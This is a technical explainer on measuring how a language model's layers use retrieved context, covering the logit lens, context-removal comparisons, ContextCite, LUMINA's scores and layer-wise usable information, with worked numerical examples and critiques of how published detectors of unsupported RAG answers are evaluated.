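# Measuring how a language model's layers use the text it is given, and using the result to monitor the model

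## What it means for a layer to use the prompt

A large language model that answers a question about a document can draw on both the context, which is the text supplied in the prompt with the question, and its parametric knowledge, or "memory", which is what it stored during training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and places them in the prompt, on the assumption that the model will answer from them. Researchers have built several methods that examine a model one layer, or processing stage, at a time to see how far it relies on the supplied text. Most of their evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

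Suppose a prompt contains a document stating that Mount Kilimanjaro stands in Peru, the question "In which country does Mount Kilimanjaro stand?" and the opening words of a reply, "Mount Kilimanjaro stands in". The model has taken its answer from the document if it continues with "Peru" and from memory if it continues with "Tanzania". Researchers call this disagreement between the document and the model's memory a knowledge conflict. They like to use invented facts because the answer then shows which source the model used.

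Real documents are mostly true, though. If the document names the correct country, the model will print "Tanzania" whether it used the document or ignored it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that documents and training data commonly overlap, because the collections that RAG systems search often cover the same sources. Comparing the answer with the document won't reveal that the model ignored it, because the two agree. The problem shows up later, for example when a hospital revises a dosage in its guidelines and the system keeps printing the old figure.

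### How a prompt moves through the layers

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then revises these lists (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers). A token's list after a given layer is called the hidden state at that token's position.

Layers revise by adding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum at each position the residual stream: the token's original numbers plus everything the layers have added so far. For one position,

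$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + u_l$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a_l$ is what that layer's attention heads add and $u_l$ is what its feed-forward block adds.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions, copying it from earlier positions to the current one. A feed-forward block works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has no layers and can predict the next word only from the current one. After "Barack", for example, it can guess "Obama". In the Kilimanjaro prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "in". Before the first layer, the hidden state there encodes little beyond that word. "Peru" is many positions earlier, so the document can influence the answer only if attention heads carry that information to the last token, either directly or through positions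 in between.

"Tanzania" probably comes from the feed-forward blocks. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) relies on a widely shared hypothesis that these blocks act as a lookup table for facts, so that a hidden state encoding "Kilimanjaro" and "stands in" triggers an addition that favours "Tanzania". This is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had much less success understanding feed-forward blocks than attention heads.

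Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

The layers also do not all do the same job. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded what changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the token the model was about to produce, but skipping it only at earlier positions barely changed later tokens. This suggests that what later positions take from a document comes mostly from processing in the first half of the layers. Most of these tests used ten mathematics word problems, so extending the result to documents is a guess.

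### The logit lens

At the top of the stack the model applies its output step. It multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit), and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this same step to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, Norm rescales the hidden state, and softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. The word with the highest probability is the provisional prediction, the one the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$.

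In a made-up example with a vocabulary of three words, the scores after layer 20 are 2 for "Peru", 1 for "Tanzania" and 0 for "Kenya". The lens gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the provisional prediction is "Peru". Between layers 20 and 32, the feed-forward blocks add 2 to the score of "Tanzania" and leave the other scores unchanged. The probability of "Tanzania" is now 0.71 and that of "Peru" is 0.26, so the model prints "Tanzania". No layer lowered the score of "Peru", which is still 2, so its probability fell only because the score of "Tanzania" rose.

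Ma and colleagues write the final scores of real models as a sum of contributions from the original token and from every attention and feed-forward step. The sum is approximate because they treat the rescaling as linear.

The lens has limits that affect every method built on it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a token that ranks highest at layer 10 may not rank highest at later layers, and that information the model relies on may never rank at the top. The lens also assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates as the final layer, which makes it unreliable at early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a corrected version that recovers meaningful words from earlier layers than the plain lens does, but its output is still mostly noise in the first third of the model.

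### Three meanings of "context accumulates across layers"

The claim that context accumulates across layers could mean any of three things. Information from the document could arrive at the answer position. It could become readable there, so that the model's own output step would pick it out. Or it could change the answer, so that the model prints something it would not have printed without the document. These claims need different tests, since information can arrive without becoming readable and can become readable without changing the answer.

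If arrival means only that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last position, it is close to guaranteed. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this is almost surely true of a standard transformer. "Almost surely" here means that some parameter settings are exceptions, but random initialisation followed by ordinary training has probability zero of producing one. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state. So a document naming Peru and the same document naming Chile produce different hidden states at the final "in", even if the model prints "Tanzania" both times.

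That result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparisons counted any distance above one millionth as a difference, and a difference that small need not affect the output. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so it can fail under quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

A model can encode information from the prompt without using it. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to locate the needed fact in a long prompt. The probes could locate it, but the models often failed to use it in their answers. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) stresses that a probe cannot establish when a model uses what it encodes. It gave models worked examples of a rule, some of them corrupted, and used the logit lens to follow the prediction across layers.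 The lens gave almost no probability to the correct rule or the corrupted one in early layers, and confidence appeared abruptly in late layers.

Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence that an answer can become readable inside a model and then be replaced by another. They took 500 knowledge-conflict cases from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and tracked the rank of the correct answer at every layer. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but the model gave a different one. In 154 of those, the correct answer reached first place in the middle layers and dropped later. In the other 128, it stayed first until the last step. For example, one query asked how many episodes a season of *The Curse of Oak Island* had. The middle layers strongly favoured the correct answer, 111, but the model answered 5.

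The count of 282 calls for some caution, because an answer needs to rank first at only one of several dozen layers to be included. Without a figure for how often wrong answers also reach the top for a layer or two, it is hard to know how surprising the count is. The paper acknowledges that some of the movement may be ordinary reasoning. It also describes the 500 first as conflict cases and later as error cases, which are different denominators. I still expect the basic pattern to hold, since the additive structure of the stream makes it easy to produce.

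A document can also change a model's answer without containing an answer itself. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models read an irrelevant passage before a question they could answer unaided. An example would be a paragraph on medieval poetry before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*. Across six models, the models failed to give the answer they had learned in training in over 60% of such cases. Searching the layers for an answer from the passage would have missed this effect, because the passage contained no answer.

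When the document correctly says "Tanzania", the word can arrive, become readable and appear in the output even though the document doesn't change the output, because the model would have printed "Tanzania" without it.

### What cannot grow with depth

It is tempting to picture the model taking in more and more of the document as the layers go by. For total information that picture is wrong, for a reason that Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out. Write $H^{(l)}$ for the hidden states at all positions together after layer $l$, and $X$ for the next token. With the weights fixed, the model computes $H^{(l+1)}$ from $H^{(l)}$ and nothing else, so the data-processing inequality applies:

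$$I(X; H^{(l+1)}) \le I(X; H^{(l)})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same inequality holds for any fact about the prompt, such as which country the document names. Later layers can increase the information about that fact at one position without increasing the total across positions. For example, if the document names one of four countries with equal probability, the country's identity carries 2 bits. Before the first layer, the position of the country's name holds both bits and the answer position holds none. After an attention head copies the name to the answer position, that position may also hold 2 bits, but the total is still 2.

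A feed-forward block that adds "Tanzania" does not break the rule, because its weights are fixed and anyone who knew them could have worked out the addition from the earlier states.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend their theorem from the last position to the full set of hidden states at any layer. If those states identify the prompt exactly, the total information about the prompt cannot fall from layer to layer either, so its layer profile, the plot of a measure against layer number, would be a flat line. Any rise in a real profile has to reflect where the information is or how easy it is to read.

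*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as what a limited family of readers can extract. Its example is an intercepted, encrypted message, which carries full information about the enemy's plans but is useless until someone deciphers it. By this definition, computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. The logit lens is a very limited reader because it applies only a single fixed output step, whereas a probe is trained to extract the information being studied. The two can therefore produce different profiles from the same hidden states without either being wrong.

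Chedid also distinguishes the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by reading information badly. In the Kilimanjaro example, suppose half of all prompts call for a prediction of 90% "Peru" and 10% "Tanzania", and the other half call for the reverse. If the hidden state is identical for both, the best available prediction is 50–50, which adds an average loss of 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An output step that predicts 60–40 instead adds another 0.020. A better output step can remove the 0.020 but not the 0.368. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the loss from missing information should be zero at the last position of a real transformer's final layer, at least in exact arithmetic, so a poor prediction there points to an output step that reads the hidden state badly. Before any attention head has copied the relevant information to the answer position, however,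 that information is missing there.

### AUROC, the usual yardstick

A measure of context use gives each answer a score, and someone has to check whether the score separates bad answers from good ones. Most papers report AUROC (often shortened to AUC), which is the probability that a random bad answer scores higher than a random good one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Say two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad answer scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on any alarm threshold, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce.

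The same arithmetic works for any two groups. Yu and colleagues used it to test whether a model's internal states differ between passages it saw in training and passages it didn't, since it could answer from memory only if it had seen the passage. Across nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, standard scores based on the probability the model assigns to the text reached 0.55 to 0.60, barely above chance. Comparing internal states with and without the passage reached 0.71 to 0.95.

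Those numbers show that the inside of the model carries a signal that its output mostly lacks, but it is less certain what the signal tracks. Yu and colleagues note that a model that has seen a passage can recall it but may not have done so. Many of their "unseen" passages may well have been in the training data too, since they are Wikipedia text from after February 2018 and the models came out years later. If so, the score could reflect differences in date or subject between the two sets. The results largely held in a control that matched passages by topic, which counts against subject as the explanation but does not rule out date.

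## Removing, shortening or swapping the context to see what changes

Measuring context use requires a comparison, which researchers usually get by running the model again with the document removed, shortened or replaced. They then measure how much the output changes. Two reasonable choices of comparison run can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answer.

Researchers normally keep the model's answer from the first run, feed it back with both the original and the changed context, and record the probability the model gives each token of the answer given the tokens before it. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the wording would differ and there would be no matching tokens to compare.

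### Removing the whole context

The simplest comparison run has no document at all. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, computes the average change in log-probability over the tokens of a sentence:

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ with and without the context. The question stays in the prompt both times.

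Suppose the document places Kilimanjaro in Peru, and the model gives "Peru" a probability of 0.8 with the document and 0.001 without it. The gap in log probability is the natural logarithm of 800, or about 6.7. If the document correctly places Kilimanjaro in Tanzania, and the probabilities for "Tanzania" are 0.95 and 0.90, the gap is about 0.05. The document supports the answer in both cases, but without it the model would still be likely to answer "Tanzania" and very unlikely to answer "Peru".

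A detector that flags statements with a small gap will also flag true, supported statements that the model could have produced without the context. Bouke's results are consistent with this. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data, with the unsupported passages marked by people. On this dataset, the gap separated unsupported sentences from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.745. The AUROC was 0.700 on meeting summaries but only 0.603 on RAGBench, a set of short answers to factual questions. Bouke attributes the weak result to answers that a model can produce from memory. That is probably part of the reason, but RAGBench also has the longest contexts, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of them.

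*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) also compares runs with and without the context, but it bases the context's score on how much it reduces entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is. This score can miss a complete reversal. If the model gives "Tanzania" 90% and "Peru" 10% without the context, and "Tanzania" 10% and "Peru" 90% with it, the entropy is the same in both runs, so the score is zero even though the context changed the answer.

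Removing a document also shortens the prompt, moves later tokens to earlier positions and may break the formatting. Bouke warns that all of these changes, which have nothing to do with the document's content, can contribute to the measured change. A prompt that keeps the instruction "Answer using the document below" with nothing below it is also an odd text for a model to continue.

### Shortening the context

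Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, vary the length of the context instead. They start with only the last token before the one the model has to predict and then add earlier tokens one at a time. At each length $c$, they compare the prediction with the one the model makes from the longest context:

$$D_c = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{P_i^{(c)}}$$

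$D_c$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's word probabilities with the longest context and its word probabilities with only the last $c$ tokens. It is zero when the two predictions match. Each added token's importance score is the amount $D_c$ falls when that token enters the context.

One example is a scene from a Harry Potter novel in which an owl swoops through a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds". When the context started after the owl had left, the model's top predictions for the last word, "birds", included "him", "Harry" and "spiders". "Owl" and "swoop" were among the tokens that brought the prediction closest to its final form.

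Suppose the full context gives "birds" a probability of 0.6 and "spiders" 0.4. A context that ends just before "owl" gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the divergence is 0.75. Adding "owl" changes the probabilities to 0.5 each, which lowers the divergence to 0.02. The score for "owl" is the difference between the two divergences, 0.73.

Cífka and Liutkus stress that this score measures what a token adds to the text that comes after it, not how important the token is by itself. If a document names Peru twice, the second mention may get nearly all the credit because the method adds it first. The first mention then scores close to zero, even though it would have been enough for the model to answer "Peru". A score is negative when adding the token moves the prediction further from the final one.

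The tests covered eight English documents and three models of up to 6 billion parameters. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Proper names were an exception. They were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but they kept getting easier as the context grew, and at 162 tokens they became easier to predict than ordinary nouns. This matters for RAG because the fact a user wants from a document is often a name.

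The method takes a lot of compute, since a 1,000-token document needs about 1,000 runs, although adding several tokens at a time reduces the number. It also requires a model that can handle text starting at an arbitrary point. The models in the study could, because their training text was cut into chunks without regard to where documents began. The method is harder to apply to a chat prompt, because shortening the prompt from the front removes the instructions before it removes the document.

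### Removing some of the sentences

Leave-one-out removes one sentence or passage at a time to show which parts of the document mattered. It can miss information that is repeated. If two sentences both name Peru, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to matter. Bouke notes that a detector can flag a well-supported sentence for this reason.

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of the problem by removing random sets of sentences. For each set, it records the probability $p$ of the original answer and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model. It then fits a LASSO regression that predicts this number from which sentences remain in the context. LASSO sets most weights to zero, and each remaining weight is the score of one sentence.

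ContextCite needs few runs because most sentences have little effect on any given statement. In an example about Antarctic weather, 32 runs were enough to accurately model the effects of the 98 sentences in the context. In question answering and summarisation tasks on two small models, removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by attention weights or text similarity, and usually more.

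The two sentences about Peru show why random removal helps. Each random set includes each sentence with probability one half. The model always keeps its answer when the first sentence is present, but only half the time when it is absent, because it then needs the second. The regression therefore gives each sentence about half of the full effect (a little less after LASSO shrinks the weights), whereas leave-one-out gave both zero. It still can't represent that either sentence is sufficient, because a linear model only adds effects.

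A high score means that a sentence affected the answer, not necessarily that it supports the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence should score highly. No sentence should score highly when the model answers from memory. Because scores measure influence, the method is also useful against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the injected text was the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

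Removing the whole context may be good enough for detecting unsupported sentences. Bouke divided each context into five passages and removed them one at a time. The largest drop gave an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.745 from removing the whole context. The best version of ContextCite reached 0.736. Partial removal is more useful for showing a reader which passage to check. Three people checked 120 supported sentences and judged that the passage whose removal caused the largest drop fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

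### Swapping in a random document

Replacing the document with a random one keeps the prompt's format and approximate length, which avoids some of the problems of an empty prompt. The original document is then compared with another document instead of with no document.

But an irrelevant document can also affect the model's answer. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, irrelevant passages often stopped models from giving answers they had learned in training. The second run may therefore show the effect of the irrelevant document instead of what the model would answer without any document.

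Suppose the model gives "Tanzania" a probability of 0.95 with the right document, 0.90 with no document and 0.50 with a paragraph about medieval poetry. Removing the document lowers the log-probability by 0.05, which suggests that the model hardly needed it. Swapping the document for the poetry paragraph lowers the log-probability by 0.64, but most of that drop comes from adding the poetry, not from losing the document. A large effect from a swap is therefore weak evidence that the right document supplied the answer.

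### Choosing which tokens to compare

The comparison also has to be made at particular tokens, such as those of the question. If the question comes before the document, the difference at those tokens is always zero, because information in these models only moves from earlier tokens to later ones. If the document comes first, the question tokens can pick up information from it, but the model may not use that information later.

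Another option is to make the comparison at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. This gives a result before the model has written anything. It works well for "Mount Kilimanjaro stands in", since the next word is the fact being tested. If the answer starts with "The" or "According to", the fact comes later, so the comparison may show little even if the document determines the rest of the answer.

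Most of the methods here compare the answer tokens, but a document can also influence a token indirectly, through earlier parts of the answer. Once the model has written "Kilimanjaro stands in Peru", it can predict a second "Peru" from its own words, and removing the document may barely affect that prediction. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal states with and without the documents at every answer token. It also accounts for this indirect influence, which reduces false alarms on tokens like the second "Peru".

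Averaging the gap over a whole answer can also hide an unsupported sentence. For example, if nine sentences have a gap of 2 and a tenth, unsupported sentence has a gap of 0, the average is 1.8. That answer looks safer than a fully supported one with a gap of 1.5 throughout. On RAGTruth, Bouke found that ranking answers by their lowest-scoring sentence identified those with unsupported content at an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.736 for ranking by the average. The advantage was not statistically significant on RAGBench or with smaller scoring models on RAGTruth.

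### LUMINA's external score

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) combines a random-document comparison with a measure taken from the model's layers. It treats an answer as suspicious if the model relied heavily on memory and little on the document. The method assumes that the document is relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question.

The external score measures how much the document affects the prediction. At each answer token, the model predicts the next word once with the right document and once with a random one, which Yeh and colleagues take from another example in the dataset. Call the two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$. The score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

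$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_{u,v} P_uP_v\,k(u,v) + \sum_{u,v} Q_uQ_v\,k(u,v) - 2\sum_{u,v} P_uQ_v\,k(u,v)$$

The kernel $k(u,v)$ measures how similar two words are. The first sum is the average similarity of two words drawn from $P$, the second is the same average for $Q$, and the third compares a word from $P$ with a word from $Q$. If the two predictions are identical, the sums cancel and the score is zero.

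Take a vocabulary of "Peru" and "Tanzania". The right document gives $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and the random one gives $Q = (0.2, 0.8)$. Let the kernel be 1 for the same word and 0.5 for different words. Then:

- two words from $P$ have an average similarity of $0.81 + 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.91$;
- two words from $Q$ have an average similarity of $0.04 + 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.84$;
- one word from each has an average similarity of $0.18 + 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.74 = 0.63$.

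The score is $0.91 + 0.84 - 2 \times 0.63 = 0.49$.

Yeh and colleagues calculate similarity from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words. Their kernel is $\frac{1}{2}(1+\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two embeddings, so two words whose embeddings are at right angles get the 0.5 used above. If the two words had a similarity of 0.9, the same change in probabilities would score only 0.098. A low score is useful when the document only changes "big" to "large", but a change from one drug dose to another could also score low if their embeddings are similar, even though it could be dangerous.

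With this kernel, the formula reduces to half the squared distance between two averages of the embeddings, one weighted by $P$ and the other by $Q$. Every embedding is first scaled to length 1. Two different predictions with the same average would therefore score zero. To save time, Yeh and colleagues use only the top 100 tokens. Using 50 or 500 made almost no difference to the results.

### LUMINA's internal score

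The internal score uses the logit lens to measure how late the model settles on its prediction. Yeh and colleagues call it the information processing rate. For a model with $L$ layers,

$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1-\min\left(\frac{p_l}{p_L},\,1\right)\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here $p_L$ is the final probability of the model's top word, $p_l$ is the probability the logit lens gives that word at layer $l$, and $H_l$ is the entropy of the whole prediction at that layer. Each term in the numerator measures how far the word's probability at that layer is from its final probability, and later layers have more weight.

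For example, a four-layer model might give its top word a final probability of 0.8. At layers 1 to 3, the lens gives that word probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the entropies are 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each probability by 0.8 gives 0, 0.25 and 0.75, so the numerator is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.75 + 3 \times 0.25 = 3.25$. The denominator is $1/3 + 2/2 + 3/1 = 4.33$, and the score is 0.75. If the word had reached 0.8 at layer 1 and stayed there, the score would be zero.

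Yeh and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the model is using memory. They reason that each layer adds information, so a prediction that settles late needed more information from the model itself. But the score doesn't show where the information came from. In a late layer, an attention head that copies "Peru" from the document raises the score just as a feed-forward block recalling "Tanzania" would.

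A hard question could have the same effect, because a model that has to combine two sentences from the document may settle on its answer late without using any stored fact about the subject. Greater uncertainty in the middle layers also raises the "memory" score. In the example, doubling all three entropies doubles the score to 1.5, even though the word's probability rises through the layers exactly as before.

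Late settling is better read as a sign that the model had more work to do, and recalling a fact from memory is only one possible reason. Yeh and colleagues' experiments give some support to this reading. When they tested the parts of the formula separately, the entropy-based part reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for the full formula. They also found that some of LUMINA's errors occurred when a task required more reasoning or when the documents were too vague to answer the question.

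LUMINA subtracts the external score from the internal score, giving each a weight of one half. With the values above, this gives $0.5 \times 0.75 - 0.5 \times 0.49 = 0.13$. A higher score means a more suspicious token. If the model chose a word other than its top prediction, LUMINA first scales down the internal score by the ratio of the two words' probabilities. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

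Weighting the two scores equally is a convenience, since they don't share a unit. Equal weights worked best for two of the four models in the study. A weight of 0.2 on the internal score worked best for the other two, but only slightly better than equal weights.

### Four tests of what the scores measure

Work on earlier detectors had shown that their scores were related to errors, but Yeh and colleagues wanted to check that LUMINA's scores measured the use of documents and memory. They used RAGTruth to test four predictions that should hold if the scores are valid. The table gives the t-statistic for each test, which is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference.

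| Prediction | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H1: external score is higher with documents than without | 79.85 | 73.49 | 94.15 | 88.70 |
| H2: external score is higher for summaries than for question answering | 27.67 | 20.51 | 6.35 | 6.21 |
| H3: internal score is higher without documents than with them | 101.20 | 91.00 | 102.44 | 109.26 |
| H4: internal score is higher for text written from structured data than for summaries | 15.36 | 7.71 | 15.85 | 9.69 |

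All sixteen results are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Yeh and colleagues tested more than 65,000 tokens, and with that many, even a tiny difference gives a large t. If the tokens split evenly between summaries and question answering, a t of 6.21 corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a random token from a summary would score higher than one from a question answer about 51% of the time. On the same assumptions, the H1 results correspond to 66% to 70%, so the difference there is real, but the scores still overlap considerably.

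The t-statistics are probably also too large, because tokens in the same answer depend on each other. The 65,000 tokens therefore provide less evidence than 65,000 independent measurements would.

Yeh and colleagues go too far in concluding that a score that passes every test reflects the use it is meant to measure, because a different explanation could lead to the same results. Removing the documents forces the model to rely on memory, but it also makes the question harder, so H3 would hold even if the internal score measured only difficulty. H4 has a similar weakness, since turning structured data into prose may need more rewording than summarising an article. To separate memory from difficulty, a test would have to compare equally hard questions whose answers come from different sources.

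### How well LUMINA detects bad answers

Yeh and colleagues tested LUMINA on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o labelled the HalluRAG answers and people verified the labels. The table compares LUMINA's AUROC with those of two other methods. Length-normalised entropy uses only output probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, adjusted for length. ReDeEP scores attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately.

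| Dataset and model | LUMINA | Length-normalised entropy | ReDeEP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAGTruth, Llama2-7B | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.727 |
| RAGTruth, Llama2-13B | 0.857 | 0.768 | 0.806 |
| RAGTruth, Llama3-8B | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.750 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.762 |
| HalluRAG, Llama2-7B | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.677 |
| HalluRAG, Llama2-13B | 0.917 | 0.783 | 0.765 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.787 |

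LUMINA has the highest AUROC of these three methods in six of the seven rows. The HalluRAG results, which look especially strong, come from very few bad answers. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that the Llama2-7B test had 79 answers, about 20 of them bad, which makes 1,180 pairs of one bad and one good answer. LUMINA ranked 1,080 of these pairs correctly and entropy ranked 1,074, so their AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.910 differ by only six pairs. With so few bad answers, an AUROC of 0.915 has a standard error of about 0.045. The same calculation gives about 12 bad answers for Llama2-13B and 10 for Mistral-7B.

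Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, reran LUMINA on one task at a time and got lower figures. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, LUMINA scored 0.66 to 0.71 across three models, higher than length-normalised entropy at 0.62 to 0.65. It scored only 0.54 to 0.64 on RAGTruth's news summaries, and 0.54 to 0.62 across six models on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. Entropy scored higher than LUMINA for every model on both sets of summaries, though often by less than the variation between runs. Kuleshova and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but they had no obvious reason to favour entropy.

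Mixing tasks may explain part of the difference. If two tasks were the same size, with 80% bad answers in one and 20% in the other, a score that identified only the task would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the mixture and 0.5 on either task alone. RAGTruth has some of this imbalance. In Bouke's test sample, 18% of sentences written from structured data were unsupported, compared with 9% in summaries. LUMINA's internal score is also higher for text written from structured data, as H4 predicted, so differences between tasks probably raise its overall AUROC somewhat. Kuleshova and colleagues did not test the structured-data task, so their results can't show by how much.

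Yeh and colleagues noticed a related problem in their error analysis and recommended evaluating each task separately. They used GPT-5 to sort 50 missed errors and 50 false alarms by cause. It attributed 64% of the missed errors to low scores on summaries, where averaging over many supported claims hides a single false one. It attributed 32% of the false alarms to wrong labels in the dataset and 24% to poor documents, leaving 44% without a specific explanation.

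### Noisy documents and other scoring models

Real retrieval systems often return incomplete documents. To imitate this, Yeh and colleagues deleted up to 30% of the sentences from the right document and added up to 30% of them to the random one. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many flagged answers are bad as the threshold changes. The area fell by more than 0.1 for Llama2-13B but stayed roughly stable for the other three models, although deleting sentences improved it for Llama3-8B.

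They present this as robustness, which is useful in practice, but it also raises a doubt about what the score measures. The answers and their labels stayed the same while much of the evidence was removed, so a score that closely followed the evidence for each claim should have changed. However, many of the deleted sentences may have been irrelevant, and the experiment does not separate them from the important ones. The choice of random document made very little difference, with a standard deviation below 0.0025 across five choices.

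The last test used one model to score answers written by another. Llama2-7B scored Llama3-8B's answers about as well as Llama3-8B itself did, or better. Smaller open models could also score answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is convenient for an operator using a model whose internal states are not public.

Using a separate model to score the answer also changes what the result means. If Llama2-7B scores an answer from GPT-4, the scores describe how Llama2-7B responds to the document and the text of the answer. They can't show whether GPT-4 used the document or its own memory. Bouke, who used separate scoring models throughout, also distinguishes how much the scorer depends on a passage from how the original model used it. A separate scorer can still help find unsupported text, but finding out what happened inside the model that wrote the answer requires examining that model.

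## Tracking the context's effect on each layer's provisional prediction

Researchers can also apply the logit lens to runs with and without the context and compare the results at every layer. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) adds up the differences across layers to get a single score, layer-wise usable information (LI), and treats a low score as a sign that the context does not contain the answer to the question. The name comes from the theory of usable information, but LI drops several of that theory's conditions.

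### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* starts from a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as every model that fine-tuning a particular network could produce. It defines the uncertainty about $Y$ as the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct value $y$ when given $x$. Usable information is the number of bits by which $X$ reduces the predictor's loss. It equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|\varnothing)$, the loss with an empty input, minus the loss with $X$ as input.

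In the earlier example, a document names one of four equally likely countries, so predicting the country without the document gives a log loss of 2 bits. If the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ always gives the right country a probability of 1/2 after reading the document, the loss falls to 1 bit. The usable information is therefore 1 bit, although the document contains 2 bits of information about the country.

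Usable information can't be negative. By definition, for every prediction a member of $\mathcal{V}$ can make, $\mathcal{V}$ also includes a predictor that makes the same prediction for every input. If reading the document makes prediction worse, the best predictor is therefore one that ignores the document.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates the two terms by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty ones. It also computes the difference for single examples, where it can be negative. In a dataset of grammar judgements, the sentence "Cynthia chewed." is labelled "ungrammatical" and scores −3.5 bits, which means the model fine-tuned on real inputs gave that label about 11 times less probability than the model fine-tuned on empty ones. Some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels.

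### How to compute LI

LI involves no fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues use the logit lens as the predictor at each layer, and the tokens it has to predict are those of the question:

1. Run the model on the context followed by the question, then on the question alone.
2. At every layer, apply the logit lens just before each question token and record the probability it gives that token.
3. Take $-\log_2$ of each probability and average over the question's tokens. This gives the cost in bits at layer $l$, $H_l(Q|C)$ with the context and $H_l(Q|\varnothing)$ without it.
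4. Subtract to get the layer's gain, $I_l = H_l(Q|\varnothing) - H_l(Q|C)$.
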